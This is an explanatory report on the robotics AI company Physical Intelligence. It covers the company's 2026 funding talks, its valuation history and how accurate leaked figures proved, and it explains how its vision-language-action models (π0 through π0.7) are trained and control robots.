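# Physical Intelligence's March 2026 talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation above $11 billion

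## What Bloomberg reported in March 2026, and who Physical Intelligence is

Physical Intelligence is a San Francisco company that trains AI models to control robots. Seven people founded it in 2024. Other companies can run its models on their robots, and it does not manufacture robots itself. On 27 March 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion at $11 Billion* reported that the company was discussing a new funding round of about $1 billion at a valuation of more than $11 billion. The article attributed the figures to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". The talks were at an early stage, and the terms could still change.

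In a funding round, a company raises cash by selling newly issued shares to investors at an agreed price. Multiplying the price of one new share by the total number of shares, old and new, gives the company's post-money valuation, which includes the cash just raised. Subtracting that cash gives the pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before the investment. Bloomberg wrote that the $11 billion was "including dollars raised", so it is a post-money figure. On those terms, the pre-money valuation would be a little over $10 billion, and the new investors would own about 9% of the company.

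Bloomberg wrote that the deal would "effectively double" a valuation of $5.6 billion set four months earlier. That earlier figure was also post-money, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025), so the two are comparable, but $1 billion of the increase would be the new investors' cash. For someone who bought shares in November 2025, it is better to compare $5.6 billion with the new pre-money figure of roughly $10 billion. That gain of about 80% (somewhat less if the company issued more shares to employees in between) is still very steep for four months. It is also only on paper, because a sale of 9% of the shares would set the price for the other 91%, which nobody in the March talks was reported to be buying.

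Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, was "set to participate". Lightspeed Venture Partners was only in talks, as were Thrive Capital and Lux Capital, which already owned shares. Bloomberg did not report that any of the four had signed an agreement. A new investor's participation is better evidence that the price is justified than an existing one's, because a higher price for new shares raises the paper value of the shares existing investors already own. But existing investors have usually seen more of the company's books and laboratories.

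Several websites reported the talks as a completed raise. Doolpa, a technology site, ran the headline *Physical Intelligence Raises $1B, Valuation Doubles to $11B in Four Months* (2026), although the article itself described the company as in talks. The company later raised money at a valuation of $11.5 billion, and by late October 2026 it was in talks again at about $20 billion, according to the Bloomberg reporting that Dina (2026) summarised for The Next Web in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

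### The founders

The founders are Karol Hausman, Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn, Brian Ichter, Quan Vuong, Adnan Esmail and Lachy Groom. Five of the seven are researchers.

Hausman, Ichter and Vuong came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hausman, the chief executive, had been a staff research scientist there, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), and has also been an adjunct professor at Stanford University. Levine is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and Finn, who did a doctorate under Levine, is a professor at Stanford. Finn has worked on robot learning since 2014. TIME's *Chelsea Finn* (2026) highlights a 2017 paper by Finn, Levine and others that has been cited more than 20,000 times. The paper is about meta-learning, which means training a model so that it can learn a new task from only a few examples. The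 company's commercial idea is closely related, since it depends on customers being able to adapt a ready-made model to their own work without collecting enormous amounts of data.

The other two came from business. Esmail had worked at Anduril, a maker of military technology. Groom, an Australian who was building websites at eleven, joined the payments company Stripe as its 30th employee and later invested in startups.

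The company first drew wide attention in March 2024, weeks after it was founded. Bloomberg's *OpenAI-Backed Startup Is Building a Software Brain for Robots* (2024) reported that robots could build cars and clean floors, but each could do only a small range of tasks, while chatbots were becoming more general by the month. The company hoped to close that gap. Levine told Bloomberg that the work would need "a long and very serious research effort" but thought the biggest obstacles had become solvable. Investors have therefore known from the start that they were funding research first and a business later. As late as October 2026, Bloomberg's sources said the company had no revenue.

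### Software for other companies' robots

Physical Intelligence says on its website that its goal is "a model that will control any robot to do any task". By contrast, engineers program most industrial robots to repeat one motion on parts that always arrive in the same position, so a new product or a crumpled package requires new engineering.

Physical Intelligence's alternative is a robot foundation model, a single large AI model trained on many robots and tasks and meant to be adapted to new ones. The company builds a kind called a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as a request to fold a shirt, and outputs movement commands for the robot's motors.

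Such a model learns from examples, but there is no collection of recorded robot movements comparable to the text on the internet. Much of the training data has to come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot directly. While the operator guides the arms through a task, a computer records the camera images and the arms' movements, and the model learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar images. Operators can also take over remotely when a working robot gets stuck, so a person may be controlling some or all of what a robot does in a video.

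A model trained on many robots will rarely do a specific job well enough on a customer's machine at first. The customer therefore fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for one robot or task. The hope is that the model has already learned most of what it needs from its general training, such as how cloth behaves or how to grip a box, so the smaller dataset only has to cover what is specific to that robot or task.

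Customers get access through an API, which lets outside developers use a company's model over the internet. Physical Intelligence opened a trial version to outside developers in October 2026. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a developer uploads recordings from a robot, starts the fine-tuning on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and then runs the finished model on those computers to control their own robot. The developer then records more examples of the situations where the robot fails and trains the model again.

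Levine has compared the result to ChatGPT, but for robots. The comparison conveys the ambition to replace a separate program for every job with one general model that people direct in ordinary language. It describes the business less well. ChatGPT is a finished product that anyone can open in a browser, and its text looks the same on every screen. Robots have different joints, grippers and cameras, so a model that works on one may need new data before it works on another, and a wrong movement can break something.

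Physical Intelligence's own version of the comparison is more exact. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), an essay the company published a month before the March talks became public, starts from a programmer who wants to write an app that understands language. The programmer doesn't have to train a language model, because the app can send requests to an existing one through an API. A robotics developer, however, must build the control software, the data collection system and the model before starting on the application. Physical Intelligence wants to supply the parts that robotics applications have in common.

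Physical Intelligence provides the model, and its partners build and run the robots. Weave makes robots that fold laundry, and Ultra makes robots that pack online orders. Both deal with their own customers, maintain their own machines and keep staff on hand for when a robot needs help. Physical Intelligence argues for staying out of this work because construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each take "an entire company" to tackle. A software supplier can serve all of these fields at once, and can learn from all of them if its partners share their data. Weave and Ultra both let Physical Intelligence use their data in the general training of a model, and both reported better results afterwards.

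This choice means Physical Intelligence can earn money only from robots that other firms build, sell and keep running, and it has to leave those firms enough of the proceeds to make the work worthwhile. A partner that grows large might also train its own model. The company still needs robots for its research. By March 2026 it had used its software on robotic arms in test settings to fold clothes, make coffee and assemble boxes, according to the PYMNTS article *Physical Intelligence Seeks $1 Billion as Robotics Interest Grows*, which summarizes Bloomberg's report.

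### Unnamed sources, and how far to trust them

Physical Intelligence is a private company, so its shares do not trade on a stock exchange and it has no general duty to disclose the price it is negotiating. The people who know the price are its managers, its shareholders, the investors it has approached and the lawyers on each side. Most of them have promised confidentiality or would lose business if they were seen to talk. When Bloomberg reported the November 2025 round, it said its sources had asked for anonymity because they were "discussing private information".

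They may still have reasons to talk. Other investors learn from a published price that a round is open and roughly what they would have to beat. Existing shareholders may want a high number in print because it makes the company look valuable, and an investor who turned the deal down may want it there because it makes the price look excessive. The March report doesn't show which of these reasons, if any, applied.

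Earlier leaks about the company were slightly more revealing. In 2024 Natasha Mascarenhas, Stephanie Palazzolo and Kate Clark reported in The Information's *Robotics Startup Discusses $2 Billion Valuation Months After Founding* that Physical Intelligence wanted to raise $300 million at a valuation of around $2 billion. One of their two sources added that the company had told investors it had several offers. The company was seeking investment when it said this, and the source's account is evidence that it made the claim, not that the offers existed. But sources also pass on bad news. In October 2026 Bloomberg's sources said that the new API had raised investors' interest, and also that the company had no revenue.

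Leaked valuations of Physical Intelligence have been fairly accurate, with the final figure higher each time by a fifth at most. The 2024 round raised $400 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. In 2025 Katie Roof reported in The Information's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence in Talks to Raise at $5 Billion Valuation* that the next valuation would be about $5 billion, and the company raised $600 million at $5.6 billion. The "more than $11 billion" reported in March 2026 became $11.5 billion.

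Even that gap may partly reflect the difference between pre-money and post-money valuations. Without the new cash, the final valuations were $2.0 billion in 2024 (assuming that the $2.4 billion was a post-money figure) and $5.0 billion in 2025, exactly the numbers that leaked. The Information's sources may well have been quoting pre-money valuations. If so, they had the valuation right and only the amount raised changed, as it did in 2024, from $300 million to $400 million.

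This check partly compares one leak with another, because the final valuations of $5.6 billion and $11.5 billion also became public through Bloomberg's reporting, and Bloomberg relied on unnamed people for the first. It is somewhat reassuring that Mascarenhas, who wrote the March story with Torrence and Ghaffary (*AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Raise $1 Billion at $11 Billion*, 2026), had also worked on the 2024 leak, which turned out to be close. Leaks about other companies have been less reliable. *Hadrian $7.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the manufacturing company Hadrian called a reported valuation of $7.5 billion "inaccurate".

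Bloomberg's March 2026 report gave readers reason to conclude that serious negotiations were under way at a valuation near $11 billion. It was much weaker evidence that a deal would close, and weaker still about who would invest. The investors remain hard to confirm even from Physical Intelligence's own website, where the company thanked nine backers in October 2026. That list omits Founders Fund and Lightspeed, but it also omits Index Ventures and T. Rowe Price, which Bloomberg's sources had named as investors in the November 2025 round.

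## How the valuation rose, and what became of the talks

The March talks led to a deal. On 21 May 2026, eight weeks after Bloomberg's report, Physical Intelligence issued about $1.05 billion of new shares at $502.90 each, according to *Physical Intelligence IPO*, a page by Forge, which runs a marketplace for shares in private companies. (Despite the page's title, Physical Intelligence has not filed for an initial public offering.) Forge estimates valuations from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out each class of a company's shares. An American company normally has to file an amended certificate that gives the price before it sells a new class, so the price of a private round can become public without an announcement.

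This was the company's fourth round in 26 months. In the table, the dates, amounts, share prices and post-money valuations of the completed rounds come from Forge, and the March terms come from Bloomberg. The other figures are calculated from these.

| Round | Date | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | New investors' stake | Price per share | Rise in post-money valuation | Rise in share price |
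|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 12 March 2024 | $70 million | $355 million | $425 million | 16% | $34.63 | – | – |
| Series A | 4 November 2024 | $403 million | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 17% | $134.70 | 5.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Series B | 20 November 2025 | $600 million | $5.0 billion | $5.6 billion | 11% | $271.56 | 2.3 times | 2.0 times |
| *Terms under discussion* | *27 March 2026* | *about $1 billion* | *over $10 billion* | *over $11 billion* | *about 9%* | *about $485 (implied)* | *2.0 times* | *1.8 times* |
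| Series C | 21 May 2026 | $1.05 billion | $10.1 billion | $11.2 billion | 9% | $502.90 | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |

### The first three rounds

Physical Intelligence was a few weeks old and had little more than seven founders and a research plan when it raised its seed round, a company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. The buyers included Thrive Capital, Lux Capital, Khosla Ventures, Sequoia Capital, OpenAI and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Access IPOs' *Physical Intelligence Stock*, a guide for small investors that uses figures from the data firm Caplight, lists the valuation as $400 million, while Forge lists it as $425 million, but both give the same share price.

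Eight months later a share cost nearly four times as much. The company had yet to unveil a product when The Information reported on the negotiations. Bezos led the round with Thrive and Lux, and the company told The Robot Report that its valuation had risen to $2.4 billion. Citing CNBC, Chowdhry (2024) reported in *Physical Intelligence Raises $400 Million At $2.4 Billion Valuation* that this was a post-money figure. Some databases give $2 billion for the same round, which matches the pre-money valuation. Comparing that $2 billion with the following year's $5.6 billion overstates the rise.

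About $4.7 million of the 2024 money went into shares priced at only $35.00, in a separate class called Series A-1. Forge does not explain the discount, but the price is close to the seed round's, which suggests that it was set by an earlier agreement.

CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, led the November 2025 round. Physical Intelligence had not officially disclosed the deal when the first reports appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos-backed Physical Intelligence raises $600M to improve its AI robot brains* (2025). CapitalG publicly acknowledged its investment in *Bringing General-Purpose AI into the Physical World*, where it called the founders "unquestionably the strongest team in robotics AI" and said it already knew Groom through its investment in Stripe. Two of its partners also praised the plan to build one model for every kind of robot,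 in a statement quoted in The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025). CapitalG had an interest in praising a company it had just backed, but the reasons it gave are reasons to expect a business later, which fits a company that had little or nothing to sell.

Physical Intelligence tends to publish research around the time it raises money. The company dates its first general model, π0, to 31 October 2024, four days before the date Forge gives for the Series A. It published π\*0.6, a version that learns from its own practice, three days before the Series B became public, and π0.7 five weeks before the Series C. The developer service opened two weeks before Bloomberg reported the October 2026 talks.

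Publication probably did not affect the valuation much, because investors negotiating a round usually see unpublished work. In 2025 the valuation may even have been set before the results were published, since DefiLlama, a site that collects financial data, dates the Series B to 14 October, more than a month before π\*0.6 appeared. But the public learned of each new valuation when the company had new results to show.

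### What shareholders gained

Existing shareholders' stakes gained less value than the company's post-money valuation did, because the number of shares also rose. Dividing each post-money valuation by the share price gives about 12.3 million shares after the seed round and 22.3 million after the May 2026 round. An investor who paid $4.25 million for 1% of the company in March 2024 would have held shares worth about $62 million by May 2026. That is a 14.5-fold increase, compared with a 26-fold increase in the valuation, and the stake would have shrunk to 0.55% of the company.

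The company's share count also grew by about 2.5 million, or a fifth, between the seed round and the Series A, not counting the new investors' shares. Most of the increase was presumably stock for employees, which startups often set aside ahead of a round. Because of the extra shares, the pre-money valuation in November 2024 was 4.7 times the seed valuation, while the share price was only 3.9 times as high. The effect was small the following year, when the count grew by about 3% before the Series B.

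Under the March 2026 terms, the roughly 20.6 million shares that existed after the Series B would have been worth $10 billion, so a new share would have cost about $485, or 1.8 times the November price. That price was a minimum, since Bloomberg had reported a valuation of "more than" $11 billion, and the investors ended up paying about 4% more. Someone who had bought in November had a paper gain of 85% after six months.

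Even the share price needs careful interpretation, because investors in these rounds buy preferred shares. Forge lists a liquidation preference of 1.0 times the purchase price for every round. If Physical Intelligence is acquired or shuts down, these investors can take back what they paid before common shareholders (mostly founders and employees) receive anything.

The four rounds' preferences add up to $2.12 billion and rank equally. The May investors would recover their money in any sale that left at least $2.12 billion for shareholders after debts, which is less than a fifth of the valuation at which they bought. An employee's common share has no such protection and is worth less, but the post-money valuation includes it at the same $502.90. Because investors were paying for protected shares, they could accept that price while thinking the whole company worth somewhat less than $11 billion.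 The protection normally ends if the company goes public, because preferred shares then convert into common ones.

### The round that closed in May

The evidence is best for the price and the number of shares. Forge records 2,087,870 Series C shares, which at $502.90 each come to almost exactly $1.05 billion. DefiLlama lists the same date and amount, but it may well draw on the same filings, so it adds little evidence.

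Forge's valuation of $11.19 billion is slightly lower than the $11.5 billion that Bloomberg later reported. Bloomberg's figure fits the share count better. At $502.90 a share, Forge's figure implies about 20.2 million shares just before the round, down from 20.6 million in November, and a startup that is hiring rarely reduces its share count. Bloomberg's implies 20.8 million, a slight increase, as one would expect. Forge may have missed some of the stock reserved for employees. The difference does not affect an investor's return, which depends on the price per share.

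The buyers of the shares are less certain. Forge names Founders Fund, Lightspeed, Lux and Thrive, the same four firms as in Bloomberg's March report. Forge may have taken the names from the press, since a certificate of incorporation does not normally list the buyers. Four investors would also be very few for this company, as Forge lists 19 for the Series B.

At least one other firm, the venture capital firm NEA, seems to have joined the Series C. NEA states on its website that it first invested in Physical Intelligence in 2026, but doesn't give an amount or a round. It could have bought shares from an existing shareholder, but the Series C is the only completed round on record from that year.

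Physical Intelligence's own list of backers does not settle whether Founders Fund and Lightspeed invested, because the list is incomplete. It also leaves out Avenir, which has held shares since the Series A, according to Forge. Sources disagree about older rounds too. The Robot Report listed Bond, Redpoint and Sequoia as participants in the Series B, but Forge lists none of them there. Founders Fund and Lightspeed probably did invest, because Bloomberg named them before the deal and a deal on very similar terms followed, but no statement from either firm or from the company confirms it.

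Access IPOs is another website that took the March talks for a completed round. It lists $11 billion as the "latest confirmed" valuation and dates it to 27 March 2026. Its table gives a share price for each earlier round but none for this one.

### How well the leaks held up

Forge's figures are based on documents the company had to file, so they are a better check on the leaks than later press reports.

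The leaks were largely accurate. The valuations that The Information published in 2024 and 2025 match the pre-money valuations of the Series A and Series B. Bloomberg's March 2026 figure included the new cash, and the post-money valuation came to between $11.2 billion and $11.5 billion. The company raised about 5% more in 2026 than the round number Bloomberg reported, whereas the leaked amount in 2024 was not as close.

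Either the sources for these reports had good information about what investors were willing to pay, or they repeated the company's asking price and investors agreed to it. The 2024 figure was an asking price, since The Information wrote that Physical Intelligence "has told investors" what it wanted. The 2025 figure came from two people who had recently spoken to the company. Asking prices are usually optimistic, and only a round in which investors refused to pay one would show which explanation is right. No such round has been reported for Physical Intelligence.

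Three rounds by one company are also too few to show how often talks like these fail. All three took place while investors were putting billions of dollars into robotics, and the sources may have waited to talk until the terms were nearly settled. The record supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that when reporters have published a valuation for Physical Intelligence, a round has followed at about that price. It gives much less support for relying on the reported size of a round or the names of the investors.

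### The October talks

On 27 October 2026, just over five months after the Series C, Bloomberg reported that the company was negotiating again. It wanted at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, and Avenir and Lux were in talks to lead, according to Dina's summary.

If the $20 billion includes $1 billion of new cash, the existing shares would be worth $19 billion, or between $830 and $855 each, depending on whether one uses Bloomberg's or Forge's valuation for May. That would be a rise of 65% to 70% since the Series C, or 75% to 80% if the $20 billion excludes the new cash. In May the company gave up about 9% of its shares for $1.05 billion. In October it would give up about 5% for nearly the same sum, which is a good reason to raise money again soon, even for a company that still has plenty.

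The October price is weaker evidence of the company's value than the last one because the proposed leaders, Avenir and Lux, already own shares. Forge's record shows no stake for CapitalG before that firm led the Series B, and the March report named two firms that were new to the company. Lux has bought in every round, starting at $34.63 a share, and the October terms would value its first shares at about 24 times what it paid. If no outsider joins on the same terms, Avenir and Lux would largely be setting the price of their own holdings. The price is still some evidence, because leading a round means committing a large amount of money and Lux has had two and a half years to watch the company at work.

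There is no useful market price to check the $20 billion against. Too few shares are traded for Forge to publish one. DefiLlama estimated the company's value at $12.32 billion on 22 November but didn't explain how it reached that figure.

No completed deal had become public by early December 2026. Sacra reported that the company had not finalized the financing as of 27 October, and DefiLlama still showed the Series C as the latest round on 23 November. It is too early to read this as a sign of trouble, because the Series C is dated 55 days after Bloomberg's March report, and the same interval after the October report would end on 21 December.

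## How the models turn images and instructions into movement

In each of these rounds, investors were mostly paying for a series of AI models and the people who could build the next one. The main models are π0, π0.5, π\*0.6 and π0.7, and the later ones keep π0's basic design. π0, from October 2024, is long out of date but is the easiest to understand.

The approach is older than the company. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces it to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google had taken a large language model that could also process images and trained it to generate robot actions directly. All five of Physical Intelligence's research founders co-wrote the RT-2 paper.

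### One control cycle of π0

A robot running π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) repeats a short cycle while it works. If someone tells a two-armed robot to fold a shirt, its computer starts each cycle by collecting an image from each of three cameras, the current joint angles, and the text of the instruction.

The images and the instruction go into PaliGemma, an open-source vision-language model from Google. It has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Google had already trained it on images and text from the web, so it could recognize a sleeve or a table before Physical Intelligence added any robot data. π0 uses the numbers PaliGemma computes internally for each word and image patch, not a written description of the scene.

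A smaller "action expert", with about 300 million parameters that the company trained from scratch, combines these numbers with the joint angles and produces the movement. PaliGemma and the action expert are parts of one network and exchange information at every layer, but Black and colleagues found that the robots performed better when actions had their own parameters.

The action expert outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. In π0, a chunk contains 50 actions. On a robot with two arms, each action is a list of 14 numbers, seven for each arm's six joints and gripper. Most of the robots carried out 50 actions a second, so a chunk covered one second. These robots carried out the first 25 actions, then switched to a new chunk based on fresh images. Some arms ran at 20 actions a second and switched after 16.

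Chunks help because the model is slow. At 50 actions a second, the robot needs a new action every 20 milliseconds, but computing a chunk took 73 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card. Chunks also keep the arms to one way of grasping the shirt, whereas a model that chose each action separately might switch back and forth between two. But chunks slow the robot's reactions. If the shirt slips just after a chunk begins, the robot continues the planned movement for up to half a second before it can respond.

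The same network can control different robots because every action list has room for 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in the training data, and zeros fill the unused places for smaller robots. The numbers are targets, and an ordinary feedback controller drives each joint toward its target. The successor model, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), ran without separate software for planning paths or detecting collisions, so the model itself had to keep an arm from hitting the table.

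### Flow matching

The action expert produces each chunk by starting with 50 random actions and adjusting them in ten small steps until they form a usable movement. The company trains it to do this with flow matching, a method that some image generators also use.

Each training example starts from a real chunk of movement, usually one that a person recorded by teleoperation. Call it A. The training program draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a time τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

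x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk. The network receives x, τ and the observation o (the images, joint angles and instruction). It outputs a velocity v, meaning the direction and speed at which x should change as τ increases. Since the mixture moves in a straight line from ε to A in one unit of time, the correct velocity is A − ε. The training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is the average squared distance between the network's velocity and the correct one:

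L = average of ‖v(x, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

Suppose that, for one joint, the noise is −0.4 and the recorded action is 0.8. The velocity to learn is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the training program picks τ = 0.5, the network receives the halfway value, 0.2, and should output 1.2. An output of 1.0 would give a squared error of 0.04. When the robot is working, the program has no recorded action, so it starts from the noise and takes ten steps of 0.1. If the noise is again −0.4 and the network outputs 1.2 each time, each step adds 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. The value rises to −0.28, then to −0.16, and reaches 0.8 after the tenth step.

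In the π0 paper, Black and colleagues give the target velocity the opposite sign, writing it as ε − A, which is −1.2 in this example. But their rule for generating actions adds the velocity at each step as τ goes from 0 to 1, so a network that had learned −1.2 would move the joint from −0.4 to −1.6, away from the recorded action. Their formula would be right if time ran from the action to the noise, as it does in much of the work on diffusion, a closely related method. The mistake is therefore probably in the notation rather than in the models, which did learn to move robots. The papers on π0.5 and π\*0.6 repeat it. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) uses equations that work only if the velocity points from the noise to the action.

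Small steps matter when the demonstrations show different actions for the same situation. With only one right action, a single large step would work as well as ten small ones. Suppose operators moved a joint to 0.8 half the time, to pass a cup on one side, and to −0.8 the other half, to pass it on the other. A network trained to predict the action directly by minimizing squared error would output the average, 0, and the arm would hit the cup. A perfectly trained flow-matching network would also move toward the average at first, because pure noise contains no information about which side the arm should pass on. Starting from −0.4, the value would rise to about −0.25 over the first five steps. By then, the partly formed action would be more likely to belong to the −0.8 side, so the velocity would turn that way. The last five steps would carry the value to −0.8, a movement operators actually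 made. Some other starting values would lead to 0.8.

RT-2 and similar models chose actions the way a language model chooses words, from a fixed list of options. If a joint's range runs from −1 to 1 and the list has eleven evenly spaced options, the joint can only move in jumps of 0.2. A longer list makes the jumps smaller, but the model still has to generate its choices one after another, and a chunk for two arms contains 700 numbers. Flow matching adjusts all 700 together and can give each any value, so it suits smooth, fast movement better.

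The ten steps are also fast, taking 27 milliseconds in total, because only the small action expert has to run at each step. PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction once per chunk, which takes 46 milliseconds.

### π0.5: mixed data and subtasks

Good demonstrations of the right task on the right robot are scarce, and most of the company's advances since π0 have been ways to learn from other data. Engineers trained even π0 on a broad mixture of recordings before fine-tuning it on careful ones. Black and colleagues reasoned that clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them would not learn how to recover from one.

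π0.5, from April 2025, took the mixing much further. The goal was a robot that could tidy homes it had never been in, but only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training showed mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from arms fixed in place in homes, from several kinds of laboratory robot, and from web images with captions, questions or marked objects. People also labeled the robot recordings with the subtask under way, such as picking up a plate.

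π0.5 learned to predict these labels, and it does so before it moves. When a person tells it to clean the kitchen, it first writes a subtask as text, and the action expert then produces a movement for that subtask. In the notation of probability, where p(a | b) means the probability of a given b:

p(subtask, actions | observation, command) = p(subtask | observation, command) × p(actions | observation, subtask)

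The last term doesn't include the command, so once the model has chosen to pick up the plate, the movement doesn't depend on whether the person asked for a clean kitchen or a set table. This lets the two halves learn from different data. A fixed arm in a laboratory can supply examples of gripping a plate, and a captioned photograph can help the model recognize a drying rack. Operators also provided examples for the first half by guiding a robot through a chore with a series of text commands while the model moved the arms. π0.5 both chooses the subtasks and carries them out, whereas π0 could carry them out but needed a separate model to supply them.

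The company also brought back discrete actions, but only for training. Its FAST method compresses a chunk of movement into a short series of symbols that a language model can predict the way it predicts words. Physical Intelligence says this makes training five times faster. π0.5 learned from these symbols for 280,000 updates. Engineers then attached a new action expert and trained the whole model for another 80,000 updates so that it could use flow matching when controlling a robot.

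From π0.6 onward, training also keeps the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language model's parameters, because the action expert starts untrained and could disrupt what the larger model had learned from the web. The vision-language model continues to learn from text and symbols.

### Recap: learning from practice

A model that only imitates people can at best match them. Its small errors also add up, because each one takes the robot further from the situations people demonstrated. π\*0.6, from November 2025, therefore also learned from its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the method Recap in *π\*0.6*. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for results as well as from examples to copy. They applied it to π0.6, which had a newer vision-language model (Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters) and an action expert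 of 860 million parameters.

After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 for the last step of a success, and a large penalty for the last step of a failure, so the total is highest when the robot succeeds quickly. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining reward from the camera images. For an attempt that will succeed, the remaining reward is minus the number of steps left.

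The value function makes it possible to judge part of an attempt. The advantage of a stretch of movement is the reward collected during it, plus the predicted value at its end, minus the predicted value at its start. Suppose that a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 500 more steps, a value of −500. Fifty steps later it predicts 400 more. The advantage is −50 − 400 + 500 = 50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it had dropped the shirt, and the prediction had risen to 600 more steps, the advantage would have been −50 − 600 + 500 = −150. (In practice the program scales the values to lie between −1 and 0, because some tasks are much longer than others.)

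Recap then turns the advantage into a label. If the advantage exceeds the task's threshold, the program adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's text input for that example; otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". The model trains on all the examples, good and bad, in the same way as before, and learns which movements go with which label. When the robot is working, the model's input always includes the positive label, so the model produces movements like those labeled positive in training.

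Amin and colleagues used labels because the most common reinforcement learning methods require the probability of each action under the model, which is hard to calculate for a flow-matching model. The usual alternative is to give better examples more weight, but this in effect throws away much of the data from poor attempts.

The company first trains the value function and the model on its whole collection of demonstrations, then fine-tunes the model for one task, such as making espresso. The robot practices the task, sometimes with an operator who takes over when it gets into trouble, and the program labels all of the operator's corrections as positive. Engineers add the new recordings to the training data and retrain the value function and the model, starting each time from the versions from before the practice began so that errors don't build up from one round to the next. The practice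 and retraining can be repeated, but one round was often enough for a large improvement.

Recap still needs people to judge every attempt, and it labels all corrections as positive, which assumes that operators correct well. It favors the better movements among those the robot or an operator has already made, so it cannot learn a faster way to fold a sleeve until the robot happens to try it or an operator demonstrates it.

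### Memory and faster practice

The models up to π0.6 acted only on the current camera images. A robot that had just salted a pot of soup had no record of doing so, and the soup would look the same either way. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, March 2026) added to π0.6 a written memory of events from minutes earlier and a visual memory of the last few seconds.

The written memory is a short summary of what the robot has done. The model rewrites this summary each time it chooses a subtask. To make training examples, the researchers gave an existing language model the list of completed subtasks, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to keep only what later steps would need. For example, the summary would drop the colors of three bowls and keep only that there are three bowls in the top right cabinet.

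A written summary is a poor record of exactly how an object slipped from the gripper, so the model also processes recent video. Doing this quickly is difficult because a vision network divides each image into patches and compares them with one another. With six frames of 1,000 patches each, comparing every patch with every other would take about 36 million comparisons. Torne and colleagues reduce this to about 6 million by comparing patches only within each frame, except in every fourth layer, where the network also compares each patch with the patch in the same position in earlier frames. The network then passes on only its output for the current frame, which includes information from the earlier frames, so the language model has no more to process than it had without memory. After fine-tuning, the video memory can cover up to 54 seconds, and the written summary works for tasks of up to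 15 minutes.

Later the same month, the company published a faster way for robots to learn from practice. Under Recap, a robot collects a batch of attempts, and engineers then retrain the whole model. In online reinforcement learning, learning happens while the robot is still practicing. *RL Token* (2026) uses a vision-language-action model as the starting point for this kind of learning. Physical Intelligence presents the method as a tool for precise manipulation and says it extracts an "RL token" from the larger model. A token is one slot in the sequence of numbers that such a model processes. A learner that works from one token instead of several full images can presumably be small enough to update very quickly.

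### π0.7: labels for imperfect data

π0.7, which the company published on 16 April 2026, extends the idea behind Recap's label. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, wanted to train one general model on everything they had, including clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings of earlier models at work. Without labels, this would have made the model worse, because it would have learned a blend of good and bad technique. So they attached to each recording a description of how the robot had done the task, as well as what the task was.

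The description gives the length of the attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps, and a quality score from 1 to 5. It also records whether the robot made a mistake in that segment, and whether the actions specify joint angles or the position of the gripper. People assign the quality scores and mark the mistakes. When the robot is working, the input specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the recorded attempts reached. The model can therefore learn from a fumbled attempt how a crumpled shirt moves when pulled. It should not repeat the fumble, because it learned to associate that movement with a low score.

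π0.7's training data also included recordings of π\*0.6 practicing with Recap. The company had fine-tuned a separate version of π\*0.6 for each task, and π0.7 could learn from all of these versions at once.

During training, the program randomly leaves out parts of the description, so π0.7 can also work without them. This allows a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step of flow matching, the program calculates the movement once with the description and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. If the velocity is 1.2 with the description and 1.0 without it, a guidance strength of 1.3 gives 1.2 + 1.3 × 0.2 = 1.46. This pushes the robot more strongly toward fast and careful work. But too much guidance can make its movements aggressive, as Amin and colleagues noted in their work on π\*0.6.

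π0.7 can also take goal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. An instruction to open the fridge door leaves out where to hold the handle, but a picture of the gripper in place shows it. A separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates these pictures from the current camera images and the subtask. The company built it from BAGEL, an existing model for generating and editing images, so it can draw on web pictures of objects that no robot in the training data has touched. It produces new goal images whenever the subtask changes and at least every four seconds.

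Goal images make training almost too easy, since the network only has to work out which movement leads from one picture to the next. Ai and colleagues therefore included them in only a quarter of the training examples. Goal images also take a lot of computing power to use. Generating a set takes 1.25 seconds on four Nvidia H100 data-center processors, in addition to the one that runs π0.7.

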